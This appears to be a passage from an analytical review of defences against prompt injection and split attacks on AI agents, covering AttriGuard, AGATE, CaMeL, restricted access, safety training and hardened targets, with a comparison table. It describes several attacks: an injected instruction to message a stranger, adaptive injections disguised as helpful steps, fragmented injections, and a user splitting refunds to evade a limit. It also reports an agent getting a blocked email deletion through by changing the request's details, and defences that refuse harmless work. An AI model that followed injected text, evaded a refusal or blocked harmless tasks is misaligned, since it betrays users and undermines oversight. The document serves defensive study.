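AttriGuard, a defence proposed by He and colleagues, tests whether an agent's action follows from the user's request or from something the agent read. Suppose a user asks an agent to save a recipe from a web page that also contains an instruction to message a stranger called Carl. When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard reruns the step with a version of the page in which a language model has weakened commands by rewriting them as reports, so "send this to Carl" becomes "the text says that this should go to Carl". If the agent still proposes the call, AttriGuard allows it. In the rerun, the agent should still propose saving the recipe but not messaging Carl.

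The second run has the same record of earlier actions as the first, so that small differences don't build up over a long task. If the two runs propose the same tool with different details, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. The agent still works from the original text. When it worked only from the weakened text, it completed 61.8% of tasks on GPT-4.1-mini instead of 70.6%.

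AttriGuard stopped all the fixed attacks in *AgentDojo* with less overhead than CaMeL. When there was no attack, an agent using AttriGuard completed 67.4% of tasks with Gemini, ten percentage points more than the undefended agent, and 54.4% with Llama, five points fewer. The defended agent took about three times as long as an undefended one.

The researchers also let an attacking program adapt to the defence, with up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The program succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama, compared with 24.6% to 82.0% against other defences. The comparison didn't include CaMeL. In every successful case, the attacker's goal could pass as a helpful step in the user's task. Most often, the goal was a visit to a certain website for more information.

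These tests used whole injections. Fragments worded as plain statements would leave little for AttriGuard to weaken. But the attacks in *Divide and Inject* also included an instruction to combine the fragments. AttriGuard's rewriting might weaken that instruction, though nobody appears to have tested this.

AttriGuard also has trouble when the user lets outside text make decisions. He et al. excluded 62 of 944 attack cases, partly because the user had told the agent to follow a file that an attacker could edit. Chang et al. point out that even a trusted source shouldn't have unlimited authority, because the user's task still sets the limits.

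### Recording where each file came from

The defences so far work mainly within one task. Protection across tasks needs a record of each file's origin, such as the labels that Lin and colleagues proposed but haven't built. They don't know how much storage the labels would take.

*AGATE* is closer to a working version. It records which files and web pages an agent has read and which files it has written. When the agent tries to send data out or change something important, AGATE compares the content with those records. It separately checks whether the operator or an authorised person has approved the action. A sentence in a document saying "the manager has approved this" doesn't count as approval. An approval covers only the exact action the person saw. Changes to the agent's protected long-term memory remain drafts until the operator accepts them.

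The tests of AGATE included attacks with several steps, but these split up the agent's actions rather than the text of an instruction. In one case, AGATE refused a request to delete emails permanently, but the agent changed the details and got a second request through. AGATE also refused at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. People routinely copy text between files, and a record of where the text came from doesn't show why they copied it.

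AGATE is meant to reach the same verdict however an attacker divides the work, a property the paper calls "decomposition invariance". The paper hasn't yet tested whether AGATE does.

### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL and AttriGuard trust the user's request, so they would carry out each part of a divided task. AGATE can restrict a user if somebody else operates the agent, as in a company. Its design lets the operator limit the total across actions as well as each action. If the operator limits total refunds to $500, AGATE would block the ninth refund from a dishonest employee who tried to refund $60 at a time. But a person who runs the agent on their own computer can change the rules.

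A provider can instead reserve its most capable models for certain users. This requires no judgement about individual requests, but it prevents only misuse that depends on those models' extra capability. In one of the 2026 tests by Russinovich and colleagues, denying a weak model GPT-5.5's help would have prevented only three of its 17 successes. This evidence is indirect, and there seems to be no 2026 study of how many real attacks restricted access prevents. The restriction also shuts out people with harmless uses for the models.

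Providers can make exceptions for verified users, such as security researchers. Anthropic has published no figures on how much its stricter verification reduced split attacks.

Developers could also train models to consider what a series of requests might achieve. In the closest 2026 evidence, Fu and colleagues tested extra safety training, which helped against split requests but made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. Their tests put all the pieces of a request in a single prompt. If the pieces came in separate sessions, the model would also need some memory of the earlier ones. Steinberg and Gal gave coding agents that memory without special training, and attacks still mostly succeeded. No one appears to have tested the training and memory together.

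The last option is to make the targets harder to attack. If a company fixes a flaw in its software, an attacker can't exploit it, regardless of who helped find it or where the attacker put the answers together. If no agent can alter a company's audit records, a request to falsify them fails at the final step, even when it is split into pieces.

The 2026 evidence that hardening the target helps is thin. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, AI reviewers rejected about three quarters of the programs with a planted security hole, which suggests checking the finished product can prevent much of the harm. Nobody seems to have compared how well split attacks work against hardened and ordinary targets. Hardening is difficult when the target is the general public, as in fraud or harassment.

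The table compares the defences. Only the last two rows offer protection when an attacker combines the answers outside the system.

| Defence | What it must see | Cost to legitimate users | Where reassembly can happen | Evidence on split attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate planner and reader (CaMeL) | The user's request, tool calls and data labels | About 20 points fewer tasks completed on two older models, and much slower | In the target model, or in another agent if labels travel with messages | None, whole injections only |
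| Rules for tool calls | Each proposed action | 1% of harmless calls interrupted in *LivePI* | In the target model or another agent, if the final action breaks a rule | None in *LivePI*, whole injections only |
| Causal test (AttriGuard) | Each proposed action and everything the agent has read | About three times slower | In the target model | None, whole injections only |
| Records of origin (AGATE) | Files read and written, approvals and outgoing data | Refusals in six of 11 harmless scenarios | In the target model or another agent, including later sessions | Attacks with several steps |
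| Training on the purpose of a sequence | The earlier requests | Many more refusals of harmless prompts in one test | In the target model | Split requests in one prompt |
| Restricted access and verified users | Who the user is | Some users lose access, others must prove their identity | Anywhere, unless the attacker can use another model | Indirect, from measurements of uplift |
| Hardened targets | Nothing about the attacker's requests | Extra approvals and maintenance | Anywhere | Reviews of finished code only |
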